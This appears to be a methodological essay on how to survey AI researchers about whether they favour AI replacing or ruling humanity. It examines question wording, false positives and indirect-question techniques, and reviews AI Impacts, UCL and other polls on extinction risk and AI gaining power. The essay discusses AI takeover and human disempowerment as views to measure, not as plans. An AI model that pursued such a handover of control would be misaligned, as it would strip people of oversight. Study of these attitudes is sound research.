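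Seemingly small changes in wording can produce quite different answers from experts, so AI Impacts gives randomly chosen groups different versions of some questions. Its extinction questions cover "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which suits a survey about catastrophe in general. A survey of views that favour AI over humanity would fail to distinguish the replacement view from the handover view if it copied that phrase.

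Loaded wording distorts the results far more. In the previous section's invented group of 1,000 researchers, the neutral preference question would find only the 10 who want replacement, or 1%. Suppose the survey instead asks, "Should humanity selfishly stand in the way of wiser and happier minds?" The 200 who want or would accept replacement, a fully digital humanity or AI rule would probably say no. A third of the 600 who hold none of these views might also say no, because they have nothing against wise and happy minds and don't want to sound selfish. With 400 people saying no, a headline could report that 40% of AI researchers would step aside for machines.

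A hostile survey might instead ask, "Do you want AI to exterminate humanity?" Perhaps half of the 10 would say no, because they imagine a gentle end in which nobody gets killed. The same people would then produce a headline figure of 0.5%.

### Mistaken "yes" answers

Some people who do not hold the view will still end up in the "yes" column because they misread the question, clicked the wrong box or weren't paying attention. For a rare view they can easily outnumber the real believers. The share that the survey shows is

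observed share = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Here p is the true share of people who hold the view, s is the chance that the survey correctly records someone who holds it, and c is the chance that it correctly records someone who doesn't. The chance that it wrongly records someone as holding the view is therefore 1 − c for each person who doesn't hold it.

Suppose 2% of people hold the view, and the survey correctly classifies 90% of those who hold it and 97% of those who don't. That would be respectable accuracy for a question about opinions. Out of 10,000 people, 200 hold the view, and the survey finds 180 of them. It also wrongly counts 294 of the other 9,800 as holding it. The survey therefore records 474 people, or 4.7%, as holding the view, but 62% of them don't.

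If the team knew s and c, it could work backwards:

p = (observed share − (1 − c)) ÷ (s + c − 1)

But the answer depends heavily on c. If c were 95.3% instead of 97%, mistakes alone would produce the same 4.7%, and there might be no believers.

Mistakes can be far more common than that in polls that anyone can join for a reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 such respondents about things almost nobody has done. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that did not exist. In another such poll, reported in December 2023, 20% of American respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center doubted the result, partly because bogus answers distort estimates of rare attitudes most.

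Mercer notes that polls that recruit people offline by random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents. A survey that sends a personal link to each researcher on a list should also have much less of a problem with them than an open poll, provided that nobody can pass the link on and collect a second $50. Some respondents will still be tired or hurried, and a trap question can catch some of them, such as whether they have reviewed papers for a conference that the survey team invented. When Mercer removed everyone who fell for any of his four traps, the share who had said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 ordinary questions dropped from 7% to 1%.

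He also tried keeping only people whose name and address matched a national file of voters, but that made things worse, because most of the respondents who refused to give their details were honest people who valued their privacy. Making AI researchers log in with a company account to prove who they are would be a mistake, because an employee with an embarrassing opinion has a particularly good reason to refuse.

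False positives also distort what a survey shows about the people who hold the rare view. Political scientists have argued about this problem because a very large survey was used to claim that some non-citizens vote in American elections. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner replied in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* with an example of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens. If one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong box, about 19 citizens are counted as non-citizens. Since 70% of citizens vote, roughly 13 of those 19 will have voted, and they will look like non-citizen voters. In the real data, 85 people said in both 2010 and 2012 that they were not citizens, and there was no valid vote among them.

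Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2016), in *Learning from small subsamples without cherry picking*, defended the original claim, saying the evidence for it held up under several ways of allowing for such errors. But they too recommended asking people the same thing twice in the same survey.

Both lessons apply to the claim that believers are unusually influential. Suppose that half of the real believers work at frontier laboratories, compared with 10% of other researchers. If 62% of the apparent believers are other researchers counted by mistake, only about 25% of the apparent believers will work at those laboratories, and the survey will show a gap of about 15 percentage points instead of 40.

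The survey could reduce false positives by repeating the acceptance question near the end in different words and counting only people who give the same answer both times. With the figures above, and if mistakes on the two questions are independent, the share of counted believers who don't actually hold the view falls from 62% to about 5%. However, the survey then misses 19% of real believers instead of 10%. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since someone who misunderstands the question at the start may misunderstand it again at the end.

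### Privacy and indirect questions

People may also hide the view. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a respondent distorts an answer only when four conditions hold: she has somebody in mind, thinks that person could find out or guess her answer, thinks that person would prefer a particular answer, and expects bad consequences from giving a different one. An engineer at a frontier laboratory who worries about a leak to her employer meets all four conditions, but a tenured professor who has already defended the replacement view on a podcast probably does not.

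The pressure can also raise the figure. If AI researchers regularly discuss such ideas, as Lanier said, some people may claim to hold them in order to seem bold. A technique that makes people more honest could then lower the figure.

The survey would first need ordinary precautions to protect respondents' identities. A university with no ties to the laboratories could hold the data, keep payment records separate from answers, and refuse to publish results for tiny groups. If the published results showed that one of the 12 safety researchers at a named company had said yes, the other 11 would start guessing who it was.

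Some survey methods conceal each person's answer even from the people running the survey. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements and say how many apply to them, without saying which. The other half see the same list with the sensitive statement added. For AI researchers, the harmless statements might be "I have taught a university course" or "I use an AI system every day", and the extra one "I would accept a future in which AI had replaced humanity". If the first group averages 2.10 and the second averages 2.13, about 3% of people chose the extra statement.

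Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The list experiment and a direct question produced similar figures for how many people had received money from a party or politician, but the list experiment produced a clearly higher figure for how many had let the money influence their vote. People seem to have been willing to admit taking the money but less willing to admit that it affected their vote.

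The drawback is noise. The harmless statements vary from person to person, and that variation swamps a rare view. For a list experiment with N people split equally between the two lists, Blair and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

[p(1 − p) + 4V + 4C] ÷ (N − 1)

where V is the variance of the number of harmless statements that people choose and C is the covariance between that number and holding the sensitive view. In the experiments they collected, V averaged 0.75 and C averaged 0.025. With 1,500 people and a true share of 3%, the 95% margin of error is then about ±9 points. An estimate of 3% would be compatible with no believers or with 12%.

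For a view this rare, a direct question will usually come closer to the truth than a list experiment, even if everyone who holds the view lies. *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* states that with 1,000 respondents, the bias in a direct question has to exceed 5.6 points before a list experiment is likely to be closer, and with 2,000 it has to exceed 3.9. But if only 3% of researchers hold the view, hiding it can lower the result by at most 3 points.

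Randomised response adds the noise in a more controlled way. Warner proposed it in 1965, according to *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015). Respondents use a device that only they can see, such as a coin or a die, and the result decides how they answer. In the "forced response" version, a respondent might think of their mother's birthday. If it falls between January and March, as about 25% do, they must say "yes" whatever they believe. Everyone else answers truthfully.

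With 1,500 respondents and a true share of 3%, about 375 people say "yes" because of the birthday and 34 because they hold the view. The observed share of "yes" answers is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.03, or 27.25%, and the team recovers the true share by subtracting 25% and dividing by 0.75. If someone leaked the answers, a colleague who saw a "yes" would know only that there was about an 11% chance the respondent held the view. The margin of error is about ±3 percentage points, compared with ±0.9 for a direct question.

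| Method | Margin with 1,500 people and a true share of 3% | People needed to match a direct question put to 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±0.9 points | 1,500 |
| Randomised response | ±3 points | About 18,000 |
| List experiment | ±9 points | About 160,000 |

AI Impacts could find contact details for only about 20,000 researchers, and most of them did not reply, so neither randomised response nor a list experiment can match the precision of a direct question in this field. Both methods have better versions. *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (2025) describes five kinds of randomised response. Running two list experiments on the same people roughly halves the variance, but would still leave a margin of error of more than 6 points.

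Randomised response also relies on people following odd instructions. Someone who distrusts the method may say "no" even when the birthday requires a "yes". If 5% of respondents did this, the estimate would fall from 3% to 1.2%, and if 10% did, it would be negative. An error in the assumed 25% of early birthdays can distort the estimate as badly. If 27% of the respondents' mothers had early birthdays, a true share of 3% would be estimated at 5.6%.

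The "crosswise" version is designed to get round the distrust. Respondents consider the sensitive question and a harmless one together, and report only whether their two answers are the same or different. For years researchers considered it a success because it produced higher figures for embarrassing behaviour than direct questions did, and they assumed that higher figures were more honest. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested that assumption by asking about two things that almost nobody in their German sample could have experienced. The crosswise method estimated that 8% had received a donated organ and 5% had suffered from Chagas disease, a tropical infection, while direct questions gave estimates of about zero for both.

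Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, later found crosswise estimates of up to 15% where the true figure was zero. They attributed the errors to respondents who rushed and to harmless questions whose real "yes" rates differed from the assumed ones. People who click at random give the "same" answer half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If 10% of respondents did so, a true share of 3% would appear as 7.7%. List experiments did better, with no significant false positives in five of their six tests, although other studies had found some. One of those studies used a list experiment and estimated that 12% of respondents had dined with the prime minister of Singapore or been invited to.

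If a direct question found that 2% of AI researchers held the replacement view and a crosswise question found 8%, the whole difference could come from respondents who rushed. It would not show that three-quarters of those who hold the view had concealed it. Any indirect question should be paired with another in the same format about something no respondent has done, to measure how large an error the method produces by itself.

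The best plan is probably to ask most people directly and give a random part of the sample the forced-response version. That part couldn't distinguish 2% from 4%, but with 1,500 people it could detect a hidden group of 10% or more, if respondents followed the instructions. That would be enough to test the suspicion that the view is common but researchers keep quiet about it.

### How many people to ask

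For a direct question, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where n is the number of people who answer. With a true share of 3%, 1,500 replies give the ±0.9 points in the table, and 3,000 replies give ±0.6. Doubling the sample leaves the range from nonresponse exactly where it was, so once a survey has 1,500 replies, the money is better spent on pursuing the people who did not answer.

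Comparing groups requires more respondents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3% of academics and 6% of laboratory staff, a survey needs about 750 replies from each group, assuming every answer is accurate. With the error rates used earlier, the measured shares would be 5.6% and 8.2%. Because these are closer together and noisier, the survey would need nearly 1,500 replies from each group. At a response rate of 15%, this means inviting about 10,000 laboratory staff, so the survey would probably have to combine several companies and would provide little information about any one of them.

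## What surveys of AI researchers have asked and found

Nobody seems to have published a survey that directly asked AI researchers whether it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace or rule humanity. An obscure one may exist, but the writers who disagree about how common these views are have relied on interviews, guest lists and impressions.

Existing surveys cover related questions, such as how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, whether its effects will be good or bad, how fast it should advance and what worries researchers most. Readers can easily mistake the answers for evidence that researchers don't mind the prospect of extinction, since researchers see a 10% chance of it but carry on working, and only 3% of them name it as their greatest worry.

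### Forecasts of extinction

The longest-running series of surveys comes from AI Impacts. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four waves, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest. The group conducted the latest wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) describes a 2023 survey that gave each participant one of three versions of a question about extinction. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The second asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The third limited the first question to the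 next 100 years, and the median was 5%.

The second figure shouldn't be higher than the figure for extinction from AI by any cause, because losing control of AI is only one possible cause. A terrorist, for example, might use an obedient AI to design a virus. Different people answered each version of the question, and mentioning loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine. The numbers are rough, so a gap of a few points means little.

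For the 2024 wave, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the first version of the question, the median answer was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives matching figures.

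The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 without a big change in opinion. The mean, which Kestin and Soares give as 16.2% for 2023, hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half answer 10% or more. The share who did so rose by only about four points, from about 47% across the three versions in 2023 to 51% in 2024.

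The 2024 responses were published about 21 months after they were collected, and nine in ten of the people invited did not respond. Portfolio adds that the survey team thinks it probably reached too few researchers at frontier laboratories, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to find participants. This is a serious gap when assessing the views of influential researchers.

The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so an answer of 10% could come from a researcher who puts extinction at 1% and permanent AI rule at 9%, or from one who puts extinction at 10% and thinks AI rule is impossible. Someone who favours AI rule may not regard it as "severe disempowerment", and would then leave it out of their estimate.

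Commentators often drop the second half of the survey question. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who put the median view among researchers in the AI Impacts survey at "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The median researcher gave 10% to a broader category of outcomes, and nobody knows how much of that was for human extinction.

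A Svenska Dagbladet poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts has the same fault. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the poll defined humanity's ruin as extinction caused by advanced AI before 2050, or a comparably serious and permanent loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the chance at 60–80%. Others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate the chance.

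### Why a forecast is not a wish

Grace and colleagues also review a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Of these, 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This figure doesn't show how many of them would favour such an outcome.

A researcher's estimate of the risk of extinction also doesn't show whether they would welcome it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania. He considers that absurdly high, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. A colleague who hoped AI would replace humanity might give the same estimate in a survey.

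Discussing the 2016 results in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) warned against assuming even that people who foresee disaster will support work to prevent it, since a person who expects an extremely bad outcome may think the situation is hopeless. Such a person resembles the resigned people in Ball's lecture.

Another question in the series comes closer to asking participants to judge the outcome. They assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

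This wording gives supporters of the replacement view no answer that identifies their position. If they expect AI to succeed us and follow the example in the brackets, they have to rate the future they prefer as "extremely bad". If they ignore the example and choose "extremely good", their answer can't be distinguished from that of someone who expects AI to cure cancer. The question is also about the impact on humanity, and a supporter of replacement may well agree that dying out is bad for humanity while thinking that something else matters more.

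Supporters of AI rule mostly believe that people would do well under it, so they can sincerely put their probability under "extremely good". Researchers who want humans to keep control, and expect them to succeed, can do the same. The answers therefore don't show whether a researcher favours AI or human control.

### Why low worry is not approval

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) ran a survey that avoided asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the survey, which the team believes is the largest of its kind. They invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those with AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, and offered no payment. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations.

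The reported response rate of 7.6% corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the survey. The surveys analysed amount to 4.3% of the invitations.

One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each. Karanam lists the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a post for the research programme Responsible AI UK. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk.

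Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. "Alignment and control", a category separate from existential risk with 4.0% of answers, includes a fear that people will rely on AI for increasingly important decisions without knowing whether it shares their interests. "Disempowerment" is also separate, with 1.0%, the same share as worried that progress in AI would slow down. Together, the three categories account for at most 8.4% of answers, depending on how many answers fell into more than one of them. That is still a small minority, but it could be well above the roughly 3% for existential risk alone.

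Karanam calls the results "a clear corrective to the media hype surrounding existential risk". They do show that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. But respondents were asked for only one worry, so those who named something else may still consider extinction likely or important.

When AI Impacts asked about scenarios one at a time, many more people expressed concern. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents in the 2024 wave thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% and 43% said the same of the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. As O'Donovan and colleagues also found, misinformation ranked well ahead of rogue machines, but far more than 3% of these researchers take rogue machines seriously.

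Researchers who aren't worried about AI may have reasons unrelated to welcoming a successor. In the UCL survey, 1.4% of answers said that nothing about AI worried the respondent, and Karanam gives the example "Nothing, it's just a software." That answer is far from the replacement view, whose supporters think software could one day matter as much as humans do.

In the 2023 wave of the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of those asked said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Participants also judged how likely it was that some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer fell below an even chance. Someone who doesn't expect AI to seize power has little reason to worry about it, whether or not they would welcome it.

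The 2023 survey came nearest to the handover view with a scenario in which AI systems "with the wrong goals" gain great power and people have less say in decisions. It ranked tenth of 11 by the share of respondents who thought it deserved extreme concern. The low ranking is weak evidence that researchers don't much mind losing control, because Grace and colleagues can't tell whether respondents rated a scenario by how bad it would be or by how likely it was. The words "with the wrong goals" also make the question a poor test of support for the handover view, since its supporters want to give power to AIs with good goals and have every reason to find this scenario alarming.

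### Optimism and the preferred pace

Most AI researchers expect AI to do more good than harm. In the 2023 wave, 68% of participants thought good outcomes for humanity were more likely than bad ones. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the UCL survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw the two as roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks.

Other surveys have found less enthusiasm. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that only 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. The two surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so the gap may not reflect a change of opinion.

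In the 2023 wave, 48% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

Most researchers in these surveys don't believe that their work will probably end badly for people. They have an ordinary reason for building AI, which is that they think people will be better off with it. If they expected a bad outcome, their willingness to continue would need a special explanation, and a secret preference for machines might be one.

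The question about pace looks more promising because it asks what people would like. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make participants "most optimistic for humanity's future", if any change in speed affected all projects equally. Five percent chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". In the 2024 wave, according to Portfolio, 34% wanted faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress, including 9% who chose "much slower", up from 5%.

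The 16% who wanted AI progress to go much faster are weak evidence of support for replacing humanity. They were choosing what would make them optimistic for humanity's future, so they are unlikely to have been expressing a wish for humanity to end. The wording rules out the wish to beat a rival company or country, because rivals would speed up too, but it leaves other innocent motives, such as hoping for new medicines while one's parents are still alive.

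People who see a substantial risk of extinction and also want much faster progress would be a more interesting group. If the two answers were unrelated, about 7.5% of respondents in 2023 would have held both views (47% of 16%). The real share is presumably lower, since people who fear a disaster have a reason to prefer caution. AI Impacts could count how many of the respondents who were asked both questions answered this way, but it would still have to ask them why.

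The newest poll suggests more support for slowing down. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. At most about a fifth could have wanted to speed up.

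Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% of respondents in the same poll expected AI to have a very good or fairly good effect on humanity in the long run. The poll is weak evidence that opinion has moved since 2024, because even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly ten points, and the question differed from the one AI Impacts asked. Some respondents may also have had recent events in mind, as Alliancy notes that the poll followed the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared that humanity might disappear within the decade.

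O'Donovan and colleagues report that when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 of its members, 77% gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. This bears only loosely on whether the other 23% favour AI over humanity, because they were choosing a research goal, and most people who want AI as capable as a human presumably want it to work for humans.

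The other result is about safety research, which Grace and colleagues defined as research aimed mainly at minimising potential risks from AI. The share of participants who thought society should prioritise it more rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, and Portfolio gives 72% for 2024. This is some evidence that most researchers care what happens to people. But it can't give an upper limit on how many hold the replacement view, because someone who wants a worthy successor to humanity also has a reason to fund research that would stop a bad one from taking over.

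### Whether machines could suffer

The usual case for replacing humanity with AI starts from the claim that machines could be conscious, so surveys about AI minds might reveal some of its supporters. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the views of more than 500 AI researchers on emotions, free will and other mental traits in AI, and compares them with the public's. In the same survey, 254 researchers were also asked whether sentient AI systems that suffer could ever exist, and they disagreed.

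A researcher who answers "yes" to that question would have to accept four more claims before favouring deference to machines: that the suffering of such a system matters morally, that the system should have rights, that those rights should include a share of political power, and that it should have the last word over people. A researcher could stop at any of these steps. Most people, for example, think that dogs can suffer and want laws against cruelty to them, but don't think dogs should have political power.

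A researcher can take the moral status of AI very seriously and still want no AI successors at all. If AI systems could suffer, and companies could copy them by the million, some people would see that as a strong reason never to build them.

A "no" is more informative about the replacement view. A researcher who is sure that machines will never feel anything rejects the starting point of the usual argument for replacement, and will probably think a universe of machines without people would be empty. The survey can therefore suggest how many researchers are open to that argument. It can't set a firm upper limit on how many support replacement, because a person might support it for another reason, such as the contempt for humanity that Critch says he has heard from colleagues.

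Someone who answers "no" could still favour handing control to AI. The case for AI rule rests mainly on the hope that AI would govern better than people do, and a machine could be an excellent judge without being conscious. Alexander's argument about preventing coups doesn't depend on the moral status of AI, though Forethought's argument about disenfranchised digital minds does. A question about whether AI should have legal rights would have a similar weakness, since people can give a group rights without giving it control.

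### Criticism of the surveys

Most public criticism of these surveys concerns the AI Impacts series, usually for making researchers look too afraid of AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 wave. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts.

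Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The results give her some support on Dietterich's second point, because the direct questions about extinction did not include the assumption and their medians were about the same as for the question that did. AI Impacts has since made a similar defence, pointing out that each respondent who finished the survey had considered outcomes like extinction in two different ways, and that the median was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the other.

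This defence works for the median but less well for the mean. When participants divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, they gave the worst one 9% on average. When asked only about extinction and disempowerment, they gave an average of 16.2%. The categories are not identical, but "extremely bad" should be the broader one, so its average should, if anything, have been higher. Dietterich seems to be right that people give doom a higher number when asked about it by itself.

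Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. This is a bigger problem for a study of attitudes than for one of forecasts, because whether someone would accept the end of humanity may depend heavily on whether they imagine a massacre or a gradual fall in the birth rate.

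Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, and some researchers suspected that this had influenced the questions. Grace said that such criticism was hard to prevent. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people thought.

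Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the sample, which AI Impacts had expanded from two publication venues to six without including the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the people who do reply are more junior, or keen to have their voices heard. Grace and colleagues report that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought extremely bad outcomes were, and that respondents from the four added venues had similar opinions to the rest. Neither finding shows whether researchers who publish at the ethics conferences would have answered differently.

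O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for predictions at all. They argue that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. Dietterich similarly doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Grace and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. These problems hardly matter when counting attitudes, because a careless opinion about whether humanity should continue is still the person's opinion.

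Neither the critics nor the survey teams seem to have considered that some respondents might not mind human extinction. AI Impacts gives extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, and O'Donovan and colleagues look for it in a list of worries. Nearly all respondents surely do think extinction would be bad, but because both surveys assume this, they can't identify the respondents who disagree.

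| Survey | Date | Sample | Nearest question | What follows for the replacement view | What follows for the handover view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, extinction | 2022, 2023, December 2024 | 738, 2,778 and 1,580 authors at leading AI venues; not all got every question | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment? | Nothing about support; the answers are forecasts | Nothing about support; the question merges AI rule with extinction |
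| Grace and colleagues, overall impact | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 352, 738 and 2,778 | How good or bad will high-level machine intelligence be for humanity? | Supporters cannot show themselves, because extinction is the example of "extremely bad" | Supporters and opponents can both answer "extremely good" |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' question about pace | 2023, December 2024 | 2,778 and 1,580 | Which pace of progress would make you most optimistic for humanity's future? | Little; people want speed for many reasons | Little, for the same reason |
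| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | What one thing most worries you about AI? | Most people named something other than extinction, which is not approval of it | 1.0% named disempowerment; the others' views are unknown |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | Published 2025 | More than 500 AI researchers, 254 for this question | Could AI systems that suffer ever exist? | A "no" rejects a premise of the usual argument; a "yes" is not support | Very little; AI could rule without being conscious |
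| Cybernews poll, in Alliancy | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Should development of the most powerful models slow down? | Little; supporters may also want to take care over a successor | Little; supporters may also want time to prepare |
| Svenska Dagbladet poll, in Omni | 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | How likely is AI to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050? | Nothing about support; the answers are forecasts | Nothing about support; the question merges loss of control with extinction |

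## Judging reports of what AI company staff believe

No survey has asked AI researchers whether they favour replacement or handover, so claims about how common these views are come from people who work with researchers or have talked to some. Even honest accounts can mislead, because someone who spends an evening with ten safety researchers learns a good deal about those ten people but may then generalise to the whole industry.

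Five questions help in deciding how far to trust such a report:

1. Who is speaking? People know their own views better than anyone else does, though they may not admit to them. They know their colleagues' views less well, and a news site that rewrites another site's story knows only what it has read.
2. Which group are they describing? "People in AI", "AI safety circles" and "Anthropic staff" are different groups, and speakers often slide from one to another.
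3. How many people did they talk to, and how did they meet them? Friends of friends tend to think alike.
4. What do they gain if we believe them? Interested witnesses may well be telling the truth, but we learn little from a statement they would have made anyway. We learn more from one that embarrasses them.
5. Has anyone checked? The ideal checker has access to the group and no stake in the answer.

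### Teslo's three weeks in San Francisco

Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay on 11 November 2026. She reported that the replacement view seemed uncommon there and the handover view alarmingly common. Some of her evidence is first-hand. She spoke to the laboratory employee who saw no alternative to rule by AI, and she heard others say they could accept the end of humanity if a better successor replaced it. A few of them may have been showing off, but their remarks are decent evidence that both ideas circulate in the city.

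It is less clear what the people Teslo calls handoverists want. She wrote that many people there see yielding control to a benevolent AI as "one of the better outcomes". They also constantly discuss the probability of human extinction, and many of them put it at 10% or higher. Someone that frightened could call AI rule one of the better outcomes and still wish that people could keep governing themselves. In a later post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo described talking to the New York Times about the mood among people who create AI. She said they felt helpless, and that some wanted an outside force to stop them because they could not stop on their own. People who want to be stopped should not be counted as favouring a handover.

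Her impression would be a shaky basis for a percentage even if everyone she met had answered the same clear question. Suppose she talked to 60 people and 35% of them supported handover. If she had picked the 60 at random, the margin of error would be about ±12 points. But newcomers meet people through other people. Say the 60 came from five circles of 12 friends, and that opinions within a circle have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means friends agree no more than strangers do and 1 means they always agree. The number of independent opinions is then roughly

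60 ÷ (1 + (12 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 14

and the margin grows to about ±25 points. The true share among the people she could have met might be 10% or 60%. This still leaves out the AI researchers who never go to such gatherings, or who live in Zurich.

Her comparison between the two views is more reliable than her impression of either one. She heard about both in the same rooms, so an unusual set of friends would affect both impressions, though perhaps not equally. She also said the replacement view was uncommon, even though exaggerating its popularity would have made her essay more sensational. The main reason to doubt the comparison is that people might be less willing to tell a newcomer that they would welcome human extinction than that they favour a benevolent AI government.

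### Ball's "silent consensus"

Ball, the OpenAI strategist and a former White House adviser on AI policy, had raised the subject at Harvard on 22 October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he used the phrase "silent consensus" for a shared intuition that a handover to AI is inevitable, and said that people do not agree it is good. He added that he despised the consensus and rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy".

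He also thought that its adherents had misjudged the pace of change. He argued that if someone had described today's AI systems to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He admitted that he could be wrong, and that if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors, people might have to abandon many basic tenets of liberalism.

The consensus Ball describes is a forecast, so it could exist even if every researcher opposed AI rule. NDTV Profit quotes him telling Axios that the idea is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and adding, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." That last sentence is his only claim about support, and "some" could mean a handful.

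He also described a different group each time. At Harvard he spoke about the AI industry and its researchers, in his essay he wrote about San Francisco and other centres of entrepreneurship, and he spoke to Axios about AI safety circles. A view could easily be very common among safety researchers, whose work involves thinking about loss of control, but rare among engineers who work on making chatbots faster.

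In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball writes that people usually express this vision in whispers, if at all, and that more often it is "discernable only by implication". He has probably met more AI executives and officials than most commentators, and he may be good at reading them. But a claim about a silent consensus is hard to refute, because both silence and talk of handing over control can be taken as support for it. Some of the researchers who say nothing may not have thought about the matter. To test the claim, somebody would have to ask researchers in private what they expect, and the claim would fail if most of them expected people to stay in charge.

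Ball's job gives him a possible motive, since Anthropic has close ties to the AI safety community and competes with OpenAI. The essay carries a note that the views are his own and not necessarily his employer's. But in the lecture he criticised the whole industry, which includes OpenAI, so it is harder to dismiss him as promoting his employer.

### The Axios report

On 25 November, Mills wrote in Axios, citing unnamed sources, that a belief in ceding some decisions to superintelligent AI was common at Anthropic, and that top executives in the industry were speaking out against it. Critics of the belief warned of a slippery slope towards giving up free will.

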